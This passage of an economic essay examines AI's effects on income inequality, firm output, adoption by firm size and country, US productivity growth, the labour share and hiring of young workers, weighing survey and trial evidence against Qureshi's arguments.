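Even if novices gain the most within a job, incomes across the economy could become less equal. Suppose pay follows output, and a cleaner earns $15 an hour, a new support agent $20, an experienced one $30 and a consultant $60. AI raises the new agent's pay to $26 and the consultant's to $72 but does nothing for the experienced agent or the cleaner. The pay gap between the experienced agent and the new one falls from 50% to 15%, but the consultant's pay rises from four times the cleaner's to 4.8 times.

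Higher-paid workers tend to have more access to AI. In an analysis of AI and US income inequality, Brookings expects the gains to go mainly to higher earners, because people who work at a computer can use AI much more easily than farm workers, tradespeople or carers. Imas reports that use is concentrated in middle- and higher-paid office jobs, and that managers in one survey used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line staff. Trials don't show this difference because the researchers provide the tool.

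The example also assumes that everyone keeps their job. A company whose novices perform like experienced staff might hire more novices, since they are cheaper. It might also need fewer people, or automate the work entirely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or hiring, so their study can't show which of these happened. According to a July essay from Brookings (2026), firms are already hiring fewer of the junior workers who would benefit.

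Workers who produce more may not earn more, either. Managers at the software company estimated that agents received 20% to 40% of their pay as bonuses, usually for meeting targets such as chats per hour. A faster agent earns more under that system until the company raises the targets. The top agents had little to gain from the tool, although their conversations had helped to train it. If employers keep most of the value of the extra output, or pass it on to the AI supplier in fees, labour's share of income can fall even as workers' performance becomes more equal.

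### Why a faster task need not raise a firm's output

Suppose a new software feature takes ten hours of work, four to write the code and six to plan, review and test it. If AI halves the coding time, the feature takes eight hours and the team can produce 25% more features. Even if coding took no time, the gain would be 67%, because the other six hours remain.

In Alibaba's trial, access to the tool cut the time agents needed to identify a customer's problem by 8.2%, but this step usually takes about half a minute of a chat that lasts nearly eight. The whole chat became only 1.1% shorter. Customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, since the tool did not change the rules on what agents could offer them.

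The other steps can also get slower. In June 2025, the company that He and colleagues studied set out to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year. It came close after ten months, in almost ideal conditions with no limits on AI use. But each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check. Software took over much of the checking, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, so quality may have held up. The study doesn't measure whether the company sold more software or earned more from it.

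AI may also speed up work more than it increases the work's value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People may spend some of the time they save on things that were not worth doing before, such as an attractive dashboard for data that few people will look at. Both estimates could be too high, because the programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed.

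The same caution applies at AI companies. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that this does not mean eight times as much research, but estimates that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher at the company gets done. That assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate.

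Finally, a firm needs customers for the extra output. Customers do not send a support centre more questions just because its agents answer faster. With a 15% productivity gain, the centre can handle the same number of chats in about 13% fewer working hours, so its labour productivity rises while its output stays the same. The economy produces more only if the company or another employer finds useful work for those hours.

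## Data on firms and economies: are the gains spreading?

Trials measure how AI affects the people who are given it, but not how many firms use it or who keeps the extra income. Surveys, payroll records and official statistics from 2025 and 2026 provide early evidence on both. Large and productive firms use AI most, as Qureshi would expect, although small firms have begun to adopt it too. There is much weaker evidence that AI has already raised national productivity or changed how income is divided.

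### Small firms have begun to follow large ones

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses, which asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the latest six rounds, up to 4 October 2026:

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
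| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Among the largest firms, the share rose from around 30% in February. The share among small firms began rising later. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant change among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026. But the share for all businesses rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the same survey. Most American businesses are very small, so the overall share could hardly have risen that much unless more small firms had started using AI.

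AI use varies about as much by industry as by firm size. In May, 39.7% of firms in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with around 14% in retail. By early October, the share in health care and social assistance had reached 27.6%, slightly above the national average.

The survey counts a firm that tried a chatbot once in two weeks the same as one that has rebuilt its work around AI. Comparisons over time are also risky. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and it now asks about AI used in any business function. In October 2026, because of an executive order, it renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in the questionnaire, which might change the answers again.

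Evidence from other rich countries is less encouraging. The Brookings briefing on growth and fairness cites an OECD analysis of 2023 and 2024 that found adoption rose more because leaders pulled ahead than because laggards caught up.

### Having a tool and using it deeply

Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, measured how deeply firms use AI, with a longer Census questionnaire from November 2025 to January 2026. They found that 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI. Of these firms, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing. Among firms whose workers used AI for their own tasks, 65% limited it to three tasks or fewer, mainly writing, analysing documents and looking things up.

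Executives report much wider use of AI but little effect. Central banks and universities surveyed senior managers at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), also between November 2025 and January 2026. Some 69% of the firms used AI, but about nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

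Larger, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use AI. This pattern fits Qureshi's account, but it can't show whether AI made these firms productive or whether they were better placed to adopt it. Executives might also miss a small effect. The average productivity gain they expect from AI over the next three years, 1.4%, would be hard to notice among the other things that change a firm's sales.

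The gap between 18% and 69% shows why quoting a single adoption rate can mislead. Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, and point to differences in samples and questions. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports payment data from the company Ramp, which show that 55.9% of the US businesses whose transactions it tracks paid for an AI product in September 2026. Payment data don't measure how much firms used the tools they bought.

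Small firms also seem to use AI mostly for office work. *How small businesses are really using AI around the country* (Scribner, 2026) reported in October that 64% of 2,474 owners surveyed used it to write marketing content and only 15% to write or fix software. All the owners had completed a Goldman Sachs business programme, so they probably manage their firms better than the average owner.

### Why Americans use AI more than Europeans

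For *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries, the United States and six in Europe, in January and February 2026. They found that 43% of American workers used generative AI at work, compared with 32% of European workers. Within Europe, the share ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. The researchers drew their samples from online panels and weighted them to match each country's workforce.

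Differences in occupations, industries, firm sizes and worker characteristics account for 55% of the gap. When Bick and colleagues also include whether employers encourage staff to use AI, they can account for almost all of it. Workers in well-managed firms and those whose employers provide AI tools are more likely to use AI, but training in AI does not predict use.

This fits poorly with Qureshi's policy agenda, which gives training a large role and hardly mentions management. The result concerns whether people use AI, not how well they use it, so it doesn't prove that training is useless. Adoption may also partly cause the encouragement, since managers have more reason to promote a tool that suits their business. Qureshi could reply that firms under more competitive pressure have to improve their management, but the survey doesn't test that.

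Official surveys of European firms, which cover a wider range of countries, show that adoption has more than doubled since 2023 and that early leaders have tended to extend their lead. In the Brookings podcast *Why is the U.S. outpacing European countries in AI adoption?* (2026), Bick says use is growing everywhere but faster in richer countries. He expects the lagging countries to catch up eventually, as they did with earlier technologies. Even the poorest countries in these data have an income per person of just over $20,000, so they are much richer than the developing economies Qureshi worries about.

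### Is AI behind faster US productivity growth?

US labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates are volatile, however, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1% over the year to that quarter. That is no faster than the average since late 2019, even though AI use rose quickly during the year.

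The average is uncertain. Early in 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised it from 2.0% to 2.2%, mainly because it found people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it first estimated. This correction is about three times as large as the yearly gain Acemoglu expects from AI.

Growth has nevertheless been faster than before the pandemic, and economists disagree about why. If AI had already caused much of the pickup while few firms used it deeply, that would cast doubt on Qureshi's claim that growth requires AI to spread widely.

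Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, attributes the recent rise in US productivity growth to the pandemic. He argues that firms kept more workers than they needed, and that output per hour rose as they returned to normal staffing, without any help from technology. Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of his analysis, gives annual growth of 1.3% from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4% since 2022. Luck compared industries and found that this surplus of workers helped explain their productivity growth, while none of six measures of AI use did. He also cites an estimate of total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard firms work their staff and machines, that rose by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

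Economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the US Federal Reserve similarly judge, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. They completed most of the work in June, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, is more optimistic. As 冯 reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), he thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to productivity since 2019. He calculates annual productivity growth of 2.1%, which comes to roughly 14% over that period, so even by his estimate nearly all of the growth had other causes. Furman believes most firms have not adopted AI on a large scale and perhaps a tenth have learned to get big gains from it. Others are losing productivity while they experiment,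 which is consistent with the J-curve. The one-tenth figure is a rough guess, but if he is right, slow diffusion is the main thing holding growth back, as Qureshi argues.

Bick and colleagues find the most direct sign in official statistics of an effect on productivity. US industries where AI use was 10 percentage points higher had 2.9 points more productivity growth between 2022 and 2025, relative to their earlier trends. European data show a similar pattern, with no such link before 2019.

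This result can't be scaled up to the whole economy. With 43% of workers using AI, it would imply about 12 percentage points of extra growth over three years, but total growth at Luck's rate would be only around 7%. Something else must also have helped the industries that use AI most. Bick warns against extrapolating from industries to the economy, and the researchers don't claim that AI caused the difference.

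Workers' own estimates of the time they save give a lower figure. Bick and colleagues report savings of 2.3% of working hours in the United States and 1.4% in Europe, averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI. The US figure is still over four times Furman's estimate for the US. Workers may overestimate their savings, however, as METR's programmers did.

### Concentration among suppliers and among users

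A few companies supply most of the leading models, advanced chips and cloud computing. According to Brookings, switching costs make it hard for customers to change provider or negotiate better terms. Suppliers with this power can take part of every customer's gain through their prices. AI could therefore spread to millions of small firms while much of the profit goes to a handful of companies. Falling AI prices have worked against this so far, but suppliers can still keep large margins if their own costs fall faster. Demand for data centres has also pushed up the price of memory chips, according to Carollo and colleagues.

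Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that firms adopting AI grow faster. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, they tracked AI use from 2010 to 2023 through online résumés and job descriptions. Within the adopting firms, AI shifted work away from highly paid occupations. But these occupations' share of jobs across the economy rose, because the adopting firms employed many people in them and expanded. Most of the data come from before generative AI, so the same may not hold for today's tools.

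Bonney and colleagues also find that firms using AI in more functions perform better. This is a correlation from a single survey, and good management might explain both the better performance and the wider use of AI.

Some of this growth may be good for the economy. Such efficient concentration can raise average pay while reducing workers' share of output. Suppose leading firms produce $100 per hour worked and pay $50 of it in wages, while other firms produce $50 and pay $35. If the leaders' share of working hours rises from 20% to 30%, average output rises 8%, from $60 to $65 an hour, even if no firm improves. Average pay rises only 4%, from $38 to $39.50, so the labour share falls from 63% to 61%.

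Qureshi's objection to concentration is therefore convincing only where leaders grow by keeping rivals out. The studies of AI users don't show how common that is, because faster growth could come from lower costs or from market power. Separating the two would require data on prices, profit margins and the entry of new firms.

Cheap models might also weaken the leaders' advantage without government action. Brookings reports that AI use among small and medium-sized firms in Singapore rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024, largely because generative tools were easy to adopt. The recent US figures show a similar pattern. But many small American firms say that AI is "not applicable" to their business, so lower prices would do little to make them adopt it.

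### The labour share and wages

*AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) measured how AI affected the income of whole sectors, using records that cover nearly all US employers from 2017 to 2024. It compared the same industry in different states. The oil industry in Texas, for example, employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers than the one in Oklahoma, so AI could affect more of the work in one state than in the other. If AI raises growth, the more exposed industry should grow faster once AI tools are available.

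The paper estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised output by 7%. Employment rose by 4% where AI probably needs human collaboration, but did not change significantly where AI can do tasks alone.

In an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Makridis and Johnston put the output gain at about 10% by 2024 and the rise in total wages at 4.8%. Wages make up around 60% of output, so for every $100 of initial output, workers start with $60 and gain $2.88, or 29% of the $10 increase. Makridis and Johnston say this lowers the labour share by five percentage points, but their figures imply a fall of about three, from 60% to 57%.

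The result supports Qureshi's prediction that income will move from workers to owners, but an effect this large is hard to attribute to AI alone when it begins as early as 2021. Johnston and Makridis explain the early start by business tools such as GitHub's coding assistant. Yet in September 2023, only 3.7% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*).

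Exposed jobs also differ from others in many ways. A Brookings essay on early labour market research mentions over-hiring during the pandemic and suitability for remote work. Johnston and Makridis control for changes that affect a whole state or industry, but a change that affected only programmers in Texas oil firms could still distort their estimate.

Wages rose in the sectors more exposed to AI. By 2023 and 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised hourly pay by 1.4% for college graduates and by less than 0.5% for everyone else. Qureshi feared this advantage for educated workers, which contrasts with trials in which AI narrowed the gap between education groups. Workers aged 22 to 30 gained more than older ones. The employment gains were almost entirely in states where workers had changed jobs often before AI arrived, which favours Qureshi's proposals for portable pensions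 and training accounts.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

Pay can rise for young workers who have jobs while employers hire fewer of them. Using payroll records for millions of US workers, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) finds that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. It is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

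A general slump in software or customer service can't be the whole explanation, because older workers in the same occupations did not lose ground. Over-hiring could still be part of it, since companies with too many staff usually stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone. The Lab considers the question open. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain.

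Few firms report that AI has changed how many people they employ. Tabarrok reports that in the Census survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms saw no effect over the previous six months, 2.3% had added jobs because of AI and 2.0% had cut them. The survey did not ask about workers' ages, and a firm that still replaces retiring managers but no longer hires graduates might not think of AI as the reason.

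The contrast with the experiments matters most for Qureshi's argument. Novices often gain the most from AI once they have a job, but that doesn't help people who never get hired, and training inside firms can't reach them either.

### Is technology the cause?

In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Economic Policy Institute, March 2024), Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer blame weak pay on policy decisions that gave employers too much power over typical workers, not on technology at all. They argue that wages would have lagged with or without new technology because unions declined and the federal minimum wage lost value. They consider talk of AI a distraction from these causes.

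Qureshi accepts part of this, but he also blames technology for much of the fall in the labour share. Bivens and Zipperer explain decades before generative AI existed, so their evidence can't rule out an effect now. If AI caused the fall in junior employment, that fall would be hard to explain by bargaining power, because employers already had that power before 2022.

The two views are closer on policy. Under both, workers should have more bargaining power, which for Qureshi includes collective bargaining and higher minimum wages. They differ on the rest of his agenda. If employer power is the real problem, spreading AI to more firms would raise output but do little for pay, and stronger bargaining power would be worthwhile even if AI spread no further.
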